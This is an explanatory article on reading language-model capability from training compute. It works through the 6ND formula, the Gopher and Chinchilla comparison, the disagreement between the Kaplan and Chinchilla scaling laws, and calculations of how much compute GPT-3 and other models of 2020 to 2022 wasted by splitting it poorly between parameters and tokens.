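# Reading AI capability from training compute: models with similar compute and very different results

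## What a training compute figure counts

The AI laboratory DeepMind trained two language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with about the same amount of computation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, Gopher answered 60.0% of the questions correctly and Chinchilla answered 67.6% (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*).

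That is a large difference. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU and human experts average 89.8%, so Chinchilla closed about a quarter of the gap between Gopher and the experts, using what DeepMind counts as the same amount of training compute.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP/s is a measure of chip speed.) Training compute is a common shorthand for a model's scale, with some reason. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's error falls smoothly as compute grows, along trends that in some cases span more than seven orders of magnitude, provided the developer increases the model's size and the amount of training text together. A compute figure alone doesn't show whether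 the developer did this.

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token, roughly a word fragment, that could come next. Kaplan and colleagues' training text held about 16 billion words, or about 23 billion tokens. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count, N, is the usual measure of its size. Training runs text through the model, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. D is the number of tokens processed in training, with text that is used twice counted twice.

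Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Lower is better, but no model reaches zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Loss also depends on how the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) divides the text, so values are comparable only on the same text with the same tokenizer.

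Unlike loss, a benchmark score measures the share of questions that a model gets right on a fixed test. Models that predict text better tend to score higher, but the gain varies from test to test, and some tests show none. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, compares it with a family of smaller models that DeepMind trained alongside it, the largest of which had 7.1 billion parameters. Perplexity (loss on another scale, where lower is still better) on a set of Wikipedia articles fell from 10.8 for that model to 8.05 for Gopher. Accuracy rose from 59.7% to 83.1% on a test of detecting dark humour, but fell from 54.0% to 50.8% on a test of causal judgment, though that drop may be noise.

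Inferring what a model can do from its training compute takes two inexact steps. The first is to estimate the model's loss from the compute, and the second is to estimate its performance on the test in question from that loss.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The standard rule for estimating training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used it in 2020, and *CWM* (2025), which describes an open-weights model for code, sets out the arithmetic.

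Nearly all the work in a language model consists of multiplying incoming numbers by parameters and adding up the results. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter therefore requires 2 operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass works from the error back through the layers. For each parameter, it calculates how the error would change if the parameter changed, which is used to adjust the parameter. It also calculates how the error would change if the incoming number changed, which is used to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass requires 4 operations. The total for both passes is 6 operations per parameter per token.

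Gopher has 280 billion parameters and DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP

Some papers would give this as about 5,800 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying scaling, still uses the factor of 6. Most of what the short rule omits is attention, the operation by which a model compares each token with the earlier ones in the same passage. Attention takes more compute as the passage gets longer and needs no parameters of its own. *CWM* puts it at 6SdL operations per token, for a passage of S tokens and a model with L layers of width d. A standard model of that shape has about 12Ld² parameters, so attention adds a fraction S/12d to the 6ND total. For Gopher, with a width of 16,384 and passages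 of 2,048 tokens, that is about 1%. At Chinchilla's width of 8,192, attention would add 100% for passages of about 98,000 tokens, so 6ND can badly undercount the compute used to train on very long passages.

Researchers also differ on which parameters to count in N. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues include them. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) excludes the input embeddings but includes the final layer that produces the prediction. The choice makes little difference for large models. Hoffmann and colleagues compared their own, more detailed count of training compute with 6ND for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the ratio stayed between 0.99 and 1.10.

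*Scaling Language Models* reports 6.31 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, which includes recomputation. To save memory, DeepMind's software discarded intermediate results from the forward pass and calculated them again during the backward pass. This amounts to a second forward pass, so training used 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, a third more compute, without making the model any better. Hoffmann and colleagues later gave 5.76 × 10²³ for the same run and attributed the change to a slightly more accurate calculation. They count embeddings, attention and the output layer explicitly, but those terms don't seem to explain why their number is above the 5.04 × 10²³ that 6 operations per parameter per token would give. Applied to Gopher's dimensions, the terms they list come to only about 4.75 × 10²³, which is also roughly what remains of 6.31 × 10²³ without the recomputation. Hoffmann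 and colleagues publish no breakdown for Gopher that would explain the difference.

The highest of these numbers is only a third above the lowest, a minor difference for judging capability. But it is a fair example of how much careful counts of one well-documented run can differ.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

The rule needs one change for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The other experts add no compute for that token, so N should be the number of active parameters, which are those in the chosen experts and in the parts of the model that every token passes through. *Estimation*, the research institute Epoch AI's guide to how it works out the entries in its database of AI models, applies the same rule.

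Training a model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the total parameter count in the formula instead of the active count gives 6 × 10²⁴, which is ten times too high.

### What the figure does not record

Because C depends only on the product of N and D, very different models share the same figure. All of these come to 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP:

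| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 84 billion | 0.08 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 17 |
| 7 billion | 12 trillion | 1,714 |

Nobody would expect these four to perform equally well. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, is close to the third row. The short rule gives 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP for Chinchilla, which is about a sixth more than it gives for Gopher but within about 2% of Hoffmann and colleagues' figure for Gopher.

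The formula has no term for the quality of the text either, so a trillion tokens of textbooks take the same compute to process as a trillion tokens of spam. It also usually leaves out the compute that other models used to write or filter the text. As a result, the same figure can correspond to quite different capabilities in a 2020 model and a recent one. Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, does substantially better on MMLU than the company's 2020 model GPT-3, with the same training compute.

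### Where the figures come from

Even when a developer publishes a training compute figure, its meaning depends on what the developer counted. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts them as two, because chip makers usually do so when they state a chip's peak speed. Published figures also tend to cover only the successful run. *Scaling Language Models* describes its figure as a lower bound because it leaves out development work and interruptions. Many figures come with little information about post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Epoch AI's database lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column, and the institute finds too little public data on post-training to estimate a reliable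 trend.

The next best source is a paper that gives N and D, from which anyone can calculate 6ND. Epoch AI prefers this method to estimating compute from hardware whenever the details allow it.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak the run achieved. OpenAI disclosed that training ImageGPT, an image model, took roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip. The V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations a second in the number format that OpenAI probably used. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch AI estimates 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Utilisation usually has to be guessed, and Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 models when it broke down the growth of training compute into its causes. But large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, so a wrong guess causes only a limited error. The number format can matter more.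 The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, did not report which format they used, and Epoch AI estimates that this could change the result by a factor of 4.

When even the hardware is unknown, an analyst can estimate compute from benchmark scores. The analyst fits a curve through models whose compute and scores are both public, then reads off the compute that would match the new model's scores. Such an estimate is useless for inferring capability from compute, because it is already based on the model's measured capability. Epoch AI itself warns against using these estimates to study how benchmarks relate to compute.

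Epoch AI grades its entries by how far off they might be, and these grades are a sensible default for figures from other sources. Each range below should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Grade | Range | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | reported directly, or calculated from reported details |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | some important detail missing, as with MedBERT |
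| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | credible guesses about hardware and training time |

GPT-4 is Epoch AI's example of a speculative entry, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about its hardware and training time. With an uncertainty of a factor of 31 in each direction, a speculative figure of 10²⁵ FLOP is compatible with anything from 3.2 × 10²³, which is less than Gopher's training compute, to 3.1 × 10²⁶.

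For most closed frontier models, the public now has only an estimate of training compute or no figure at all. In September 2025, the background text to RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) described the exact compute of most frontier models as often proprietary. It listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest model to date, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and the summary gave both models' capability scores but not their training compute.

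Epoch AI's counts of models above a given compute threshold include only models whose compute it can estimate, so a model's absence from them is not evidence that its training run was small. For the same reason, "largest model to date" means the largest model with a public estimate.

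## Checking the split between parameters and tokens: Gopher and Chinchilla

The first thing to check about a training compute figure is the ratio of training tokens (D) to parameters (N). Gopher had about 1.1 training tokens per parameter and Chinchilla had 20. When DeepMind trained Gopher, the best-known published advice pointed to an even lower ratio.

### The advice of 2020

That advice came from Kaplan and colleagues. As Hoffmann and colleagues summarise it, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. (Kaplan and colleagues round these numbers to 5 and 2.) After three tenfold increases, which multiply compute by a thousand, the model is 166 times larger, the training text is less than 6 times longer, and the number of tokens per parameter has fallen almost 30-fold.

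Researchers usually describe the best split between parameters and tokens with two exponents. The best number of parameters N grows in proportion to C^a, and the best number of tokens D grows in proportion to C^b, where C is training compute. Because C ≈ 6ND, a and b have to add up to 1. Kaplan and colleagues found a = 0.73 and b = 0.27.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They had found that large models need less text than small models to reach a given loss. They concluded that the most compute-efficient way to reach a low loss is to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off.

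Applied literally, the rule leads to enormous models, and by its standard Gopher was too small. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Tomer Porian and colleagues write the rule as N = 1.3 billion × C^0.73, where N is the best number of parameters and C is the compute in petaflop-days. Gopher's training took about 6,700 petaflop-days, by DeepMind's later count. For that budget, the formula gives about 800 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute for about 120 billion tokens.

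But the largest model in the 2020 study had 1.5 billion parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their rule could not hold forever. One of their laws predicted loss from compute, and another predicted the lowest loss a given amount of text could support. Because the rule adds so little text as compute grows, the loss predicted from compute eventually drops below the limit set by the text. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, which is close to Gopher's training compute. They expected their laws to fail at or before that point.

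### DeepMind's 400 training runs

DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the split between parameters and tokens with the lowest loss at each compute budget. The models had between 70 million and just over 16 billion parameters, and trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens.

The methods depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally raise it from near zero during a short warmup, then lower it gradually over the rest of the run. DeepMind lowered it by a factor of 10, along a cosine curve. Much of the final improvement in loss comes as the rate falls, so a run that stops while the rate is still high ends with a higher loss than it could have reached. Hoffmann and colleagues found that results were clearly worse when the planned schedule was more than 25% longer than the actual run.

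Their first method uses whole training curves:

1. Take a range of model sizes, from 70 million to about 10 billion parameters, and train each size four times. The longest of the four schedules covers 16 times as many tokens as the shortest.
2. Smooth the loss curve of each run and convert tokens into FLOP. Each run now gives a loss for every amount of compute along the way.
3. At each of 1,500 compute values, find the run with the lowest loss, and note its model size and the number of tokens it has processed so far.
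4. Fit a power law through the winning sizes and another through the winning token counts.

The exponents were 0.50 for both parameters and tokens. Every lowest-loss point was in the last 15% of its training run, which supports ending the learning-rate schedule when training ends.

The second method fixes the compute in advance. DeepMind chose nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and at each budget trained models of many sizes. The budget and the size together determine the number of tokens. At 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, for instance, a model with 1 billion parameters gets about 500 billion tokens and a model with 16 billion gets about 31 billion. The small model has too little capacity and the large one sees too little text, so both do worse than something in between. Plotting final loss against model size gives a valley. Hoffmann and colleagues call the curve an IsoFLOP profile, because every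 point on it has the same FLOP. They fitted a parabola to each valley, read off the size at the bottom, and fitted power laws through the nine answers. This time the exponents were 0.49 and 0.51. (A third method, which fits a formula for the loss, gave 0.46 and 0.54, though *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the reported precision of that fit.)

With equal exponents, ten times more compute means about 3.2 times more parameters and 3.2 times more tokens, so the ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same at every scale. From the first method, Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 1 billion parameters should get 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion 205 billion, and one with 67 billion 1.5 trillion. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these projections. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule minimises only the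 training loss at a fixed training budget, and that a developer who cares about the cost of running the model may have good reasons to train on far more tokens per parameter.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also approximate. For Gopher's budget, the first method recommends 67 billion parameters and the third recommends 40 billion, or about 60 tokens per parameter. Some evidence suggests the smaller size could be closer to the optimum. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the small, medium and large runs separately, the lines had different slopes, and the trend suggested that even smaller models might be best at high budgets. They left this curvature out of their analysis.

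The result didn't depend much on the training text. DeepMind repeated the second method on C4, a collection of web pages, and got exponents of 0.50 for parameters and 0.50 for tokens. On computer code from GitHub, it got 0.53 and 0.47. All these runs made less than one full pass through their data, so they don't show what happens when a developer has to repeat data.

### Two tests of the prediction

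Hoffmann and colleagues first tested their recommendation against the 2020 one at 10²¹ FLOP. They calculated that Kaplan and colleagues would recommend 4.68 billion parameters, while their own first method recommended 2.86 billion. (The formula quoted earlier gives 7.8 billion, and Hoffmann and colleagues don't show how they got 4.68 billion.) They trained one model with 4.74 billion parameters, at roughly 7 tokens per parameter, and one with 2.80 billion, at roughly 21. The two models had the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

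DeepMind trained Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget to test the fitted trend at a much larger scale. That budget is about 190 times the largest in the IsoFLOP experiments, so the trend could easily have failed. The predictions for the best size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind chose 70 billion, citing its dataset and computational efficiency. Chinchilla therefore has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, and DeepMind trained it on almost five times as many tokens.

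Hoffmann and colleagues report these scores, in per cent, arranged here by the size of the difference:

| Test | What it asks for | Gopher | Chinchilla | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (unfiltered, no examples in the prompt) | trivia answered from memory | 52.8 | 67.0 | 14.2 |
| TruthfulQA (no examples) | true answers where people often believe false ones | 29.5 | 43.6 | 14.1 |
| BIG-bench | average over 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 | 10.7 |
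| RACE-h | reading comprehension from school exams | 71.6 | 82.3 | 10.7 |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 | 7.6 |
| Natural Questions (64 examples) | factual questions answered from memory | 28.2 | 35.5 | 7.3 |
| Winogrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 70.1 | 74.9 | 4.8 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 79.3 | 83.7 | 4.4 |
| LAMBADA | the last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 | 2.9 |
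| HellaSwag | choosing how a description continues | 79.2 | 80.8 | 1.6 |
| SIQA | social common sense | 50.6 | 51.3 | 0.7 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 81.8 | 81.8 | 0.0 |

Someone who saw only the bottom three rows would conclude that the split between parameters and tokens hardly matters. Both models still had room to improve on those tests, so a ceiling on scores doesn't explain the small differences. The best systems trained specifically for each test scored 90.1% on PIQA and 93.9% on HellaSwag. A more plausible explanation is that Chinchilla was trained on almost five times as much text as Gopher, and that the additional facts in that text help more with trivia than with everyday physical reasoning. That can't be the full explanation, because reading comprehension also improved by more than 10 points, and the answers to those questions are in the passage.

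Chinchilla's results relative to Gopher's also varied by task. On MMLU, Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, the same in 2 and worse in 4. The largest gain was in human sexuality, from 67.2% to 86.3%, followed by conceptual physics, from 49.4% to 67.2%. The four losses were in college mathematics (37.0% to 32.0%), econometrics (43.0% to 38.6%), moral scenarios (40.2% to 36.5%) and formal logic (35.7% to 33.3%). Neither model did well in these four subjects, and drops of a few points in one subject could well be noise. On BIG-bench, Chinchilla was worse on 4 of the 62 tasks, including detecting dark humour, on which Gopher had done much better than DeepMind's smaller models.

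Toxicity was nearly the same in both models. DeepMind generated 25,000 unprompted samples from each and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. The average scores were 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, a difference that Hoffmann and colleagues consider negligible.

A group of 73 forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed that score in March 2022. It used the same amount of training compute as Gopher but split it better between parameters and tokens.

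### How clean the comparison is

Gopher and Chinchilla differ in more than their split. Hoffmann and colleagues list four other changes, and at least two of them helped Chinchilla.

DeepMind trained Gopher with Adam, a standard optimiser (the procedure that uses the measured error to adjust the parameters), and Chinchilla with AdamW, a later variant. It compared the two optimisers on models with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and AdamW finished ahead whichever learning-rate schedule it used. AdamW overtook Adam only about 80% of the way through the run, so a comparison that ended earlier would have missed the benefit.

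DeepMind also kept a higher-precision copy of Chinchilla's parameters. Training changes each parameter by tiny amounts, which a low-precision number format can round away. In a test with a 680-million-parameter model, Chinchilla's optimiser and the higher-precision copy together clearly beat Gopher's set-up. Nobody has published the same test at 70 or 280 billion parameters, so the size of the advantage at those sizes is unknown.

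The tokenizer changed less. Gopher's and Chinchilla's tokenizers share about 94% of their tokens, but Chinchilla's skips a step that replaces special characters with plainer equivalents (a superscript 2 becomes an ordinary 2, for example). Hoffmann and colleagues say that skipping this step helps represent mathematics and chemistry.

Finally, the mixture of text changed slightly. Books went from 27% of the training text to 30%, and web pages from DeepMind's own collection went from 48% to 45%. Code rose from 3% to 4% and Wikipedia fell from 2% to 1%. These shifts probably don't explain much. But some of the sources were too small for a run of 1.4 trillion tokens, so Chinchilla was trained on the web collection 1.24 times over and on Wikipedia 3.4 times over. This repetition took it outside the conditions of the runs used to choose its size.

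Chinchilla used a sixth more compute than Gopher by the 6ND formula, but this difference matters little. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the loss of models well sized for their compute is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so a sixth more compute would lower the loss by about 0.8%.

The measured differences in loss are larger than that. DeepMind tested both models on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and reported bits per byte, a version of loss that can be compared across models with different tokenizers. Chinchilla was better on all 19 parts for which Hoffmann and colleagues list scores. The improvement was between 2% and 6% on 15 of them, and larger on legal opinions (7%), computer code (11%), proceedings of the European Parliament (11%) and old books from Project Gutenberg (16%).

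These are also the results that Hoffmann and colleagues trust least. Chinchilla trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, so it was more likely to have seen the test passages, and a model predicts a passage better if it has seen it before. Old books and parliamentary records exist in many copies online, which makes this leakage a plausible cause of the biggest gains, although the published scores can't confirm it. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench, questions answered from memory and common-sense tests, where they think leakage is less of a concern. Some risk remains because exam questions also circulate online, and they call for care about overlap with such tests as training sets grow.

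Also, DeepMind had only two comparable runs at this scale, with none in between and no repeats, so the 7.6-point difference on MMLU combines the effects of the split, the optimiser, the stored weights and everything else that changed. The optimiser and the stored weights favoured Chinchilla, so the split alone probably accounted for somewhat less than 7.6 points.

It is much harder to doubt that the split mattered a lot. The evidence comes mainly from the 400 smaller runs and the test at 10²¹ FLOP, where DeepMind held most other settings fixed. The predicted direction of improvement then held for Chinchilla, at a budget 190 times larger.

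### Why the 2020 answer was different

The two teams found different exponents, although both trained many models and looked for the best one at each budget. Hoffmann and colleagues offered two reasons for the disagreement.

The main one was the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues generally used one schedule for every model, long enough for about 130 billion tokens. They could estimate how well a model does after 10 billion tokens from its loss partway through that schedule, but the learning rate was still high at that point. A run planned to end at 10 billion tokens would have finished with a lower loss. The 2020 study therefore underestimated how well models do in short training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this contributed to its conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

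Their second reason was model size. Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million. If the trend is curved, extrapolating from small models will give wrong predictions for large ones.

The first explanation caught on, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the 2020 result to extrapolation from early, unfinished training. But Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes which model size is best. Two groups tested this in 2024, and both found that the schedule made little difference to the best size.

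Porian and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 experiment and then corrected it one step at a time, over more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On RefinedWeb, a large set of web text, the exponent for parameters moved like this:

| Set-up | Exponent for parameters | Tokens per parameter at the best size |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
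| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because 0.73 already includes Kaplan and colleagues' adjustment for batch size, which is the number of tokens the model processes before each update. Their raw data gave 0.88.

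The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which here has about 50,000 entries. This layer holds a small share of a large model's parameters but nearly all of a tiny model's. The smallest model in the 2024 study has 5.2 million parameters with the last layer and 0.33 million without it, while the largest has 902 million with it and 826 million without. The largest model is therefore 174 times the size of the smallest if the layer is counted, and about 2,500 times if it isn't. Kaplan and colleagues left the layer out, which exaggerated the size differences among their smaller models and made the best model size seem to rise much faster with compute than it did.

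Warmup caused a similar distortion. The 2020 study gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, which for the smallest models and budgets was at least as long as the ideal training run. These models had to keep training just to finish the warmup, so they appeared to need more text than they did. Because the need for text was overstated at small budgets, it seemed to grow slowly with compute, and most of the growth seemed to belong in model size. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

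The last correction concerned the optimiser. The 2020 study used a fixed batch size of about 524,000 tokens for most runs. At that batch size, the best small models would train for only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one AdamW setting for each model size. This brought the exponent to 0.497, and their fitted law predicts a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's for the same training compute.

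Porian and colleagues reached the 0.50 exponent with a constant learning rate after warmup, and this is the strongest evidence against DeepMind's explanation. Matching the decay to each run had moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571. Decay still lowers the loss considerably, especially at larger budgets, but it has little effect on the choice between parameters and tokens. Porian and colleagues concede that "learning rate schedule" could also cover warmup, which would make DeepMind partly right. They think DeepMind meant decay, because the evidence it cited varies only the decay.

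Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a simpler answer with almost no training. They assumed DeepMind's fitted law was true and asked what Kaplan and colleagues would have seen in 2020. They converted total parameters into non-embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues had counted, and simulated 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. By their conversion, embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters and more than half of any smaller model. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the fitted law they used. Both are close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73, even though the underlying law has an exponent near 0.5.

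Pearce and Song then checked the idea on five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Changing the learning-rate scheme had a much smaller effect. When they switched from the 2020 approach of one schedule per model to DeepMind's approach of several, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.49, although it should have fallen according to DeepMind's explanation.

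The two 2024 papers agree that the exponent should be about 0.5. They also agree that the largest single cause of the 2020 study's error was the way it counted parameters, which mattered because its models were small. Pearce and Song say the counting and the small models explain most of the gap and the other differences are minor. Porian and colleagues reply that this explains only the adjusted figure of 0.73, and that Pearce and Song did not reproduce the raw figure of 0.88 because they overlooked the warmup.

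Porian and colleagues have the better evidence here. They reran the experiment at roughly the compute of the original study, about a thousand times more than Pearce and Song used. Pearce and Song's models also read only 16 tokens at a time. One weakness of the larger study is that Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser only on models trained for 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour the 20-to-1 answer. They looked into this and expect the effect to be small, but they did not have the compute to repeat the tuning at other ratios.

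All of these errors shrink as models grow. The last layer becomes a negligible share of the total, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and the optimiser settings matter less. The errors in small models distorted the 2020 exponents, which mattered because the exponents were then applied to models hundreds of times larger.

Later work hasn't settled on an exact ratio. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.518 on the OpenWebText2 dataset, but they describe a study by the Chinese company DeepSeek that got 0.578. DeepSeek attributes its result to the quality of the text, while Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek repeated some of it. They also discuss work by Hu and colleagues, whose models did best with more tokens per parameter than DeepMind recommends. Hu and colleagues attribute this to improvements in model design since 2022. These disagreements matter little for a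 rough check on a compute figure. A model with 15 or 40 tokens per parameter is close enough to the optimum that you can learn little about its capability from the split, but a ratio near 1, like Gopher's, is a reason to expect a less capable model than you would from its compute alone.

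## Calculating the cost of a poor split: GPT-3 and the large models of 2020 to 2022

Gopher was one of several very large models of its period trained on about 300 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Jurassic-1, from AI21 Labs, has 178 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG), from Microsoft and Nvidia, has 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

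Hoffmann and colleagues estimate by their first method that a model with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3's size, is the best choice for a training budget of 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on 3.7 trillion tokens. This budget is about 12 times GPT-3's training compute. For a model slightly smaller than MT-NLG, the budget is 3.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 40 times MT-NLG's training compute.

So these models were much too large for their compute. To calculate how much performance their developers lost as a result, you need a formula that predicts any model's loss from its parameters and tokens, even if its compute was split badly between them.

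### The loss formula

DeepMind's third method supplies one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β control how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by about a fifth. The sum of the two terms is the reducible loss, the part that a larger model or more text could remove.

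Because the terms are simply added, parameters cannot make up for missing text. However large the model gets, B/D^β stays where it was.

### Epoch AI's correction

DeepMind fitted the five constants to the final losses of its training runs and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. According to *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt by four researchers at Epoch AI, these values imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best at Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter.

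The Epoch AI team didn't have DeepMind's loss data, so they recovered it from a figure in the paper. The figure shows each run as a dot. The dot's position gives the model size and compute, and its colour gives the loss to within about 0.01. The team recovered 245 runs this way, excluded five with strangely high losses, and refitted the formula to the other 240.

They found two faults in the original fit. One was that DeepMind's paper rounded β to 0.28, while a comment in its source file gives 0.2849. Because β is an exponent on a number around 10¹¹, the rounding makes the text term about 13% too large.

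The other fault was that the fitting software stopped searching for the best constants too early. DeepMind had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, which made each further improvement look too small to be worth pursuing. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this after the first version of the replication came out. The early stopping also explains why the published margins of error were so narrow. DeepMind gave the range for the exponent on parameters as 0.454 to 0.455, and the Epoch AI team calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind had estimated the range by refitting the formula to random samples of the data, and each refit had also stopped close to where it started.

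The corrected formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The standard errors are 0.03 for E and 0.02 for each exponent. The standard error for B is 1,293, more than half the value of B. But a larger β goes with a larger B, and their effects offset each other, so the predicted losses are less uncertain than the separate constants, at least for models like those in the data.

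### How much compute GPT-3 wasted

The cost of a poor split is the compute a model actually used, divided by the compute that a well-split model would have needed for the same loss. For GPT-3 the calculation goes like this:

1. The parameter term is 482.01/(175 × 10⁹)^0.3478 = 0.0593.
2. The text term is 2085.43/(300 × 10⁹)^0.3658 = 0.1321.
3. The reducible loss is the sum, 0.1913, and the total loss is 2.009.
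4. In a well-split model, the parameter term makes up β/(α + β) of the reducible loss, or 51.3%, and the text term makes up the other 48.7%. (This is the point where moving a little compute from text to parameters, or back, no longer lowers the loss.) For a reducible loss of 0.1913, the terms should be 0.0981 and 0.0933.
5. The parameter term is 0.0981 when N = (482.01/0.0981)^(1/0.3478), or about 41 billion parameters.
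6. The text term is 0.0933 when D = (2085.43/0.0933)^(1/0.3658), or about 777 billion tokens.
7. Training that model takes 6ND = 1.92 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³, which is 1.6 times as much.

Step 2 shows that more than two thirds of GPT-3's reducible loss came from the shortage of text. An infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would still have a reducible loss of 0.132, which is only a little below Chinchilla's 0.157.

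The same steps for the other models give:

| Model | Predicted loss | Well-split model with the same loss | Waste, corrected constants | Waste, DeepMind's printed constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.009 | 41 billion parameters, 0.78 trillion tokens | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Gopher | 2.000 | 47 billion, 0.89 trillion | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| MT-NLG | 1.995 | 51 billion, 0.95 trillion | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Chinchilla | 1.974 | 73 billion, 1.34 trillion | 1.0 | 1.2 |

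MT-NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. According to the corrected formula, a developer with a good split could have matched MT-NLG with less compute than GPT-3 used.

The last column shows a problem with older calculations. Using the constants from DeepMind's paper gives about twice the waste for the three undertrained models, because those constants overstate the effect of training on too little text.

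The penalty is also small relative to the error in the ratio. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, about a tenth of the best ratio, and used 1.6 times the compute it would have needed at the best ratio for the same performance. A model with half or double the best ratio wastes about 4% of its compute. The split therefore matters for a capability estimate only when the ratio is off by a large factor.

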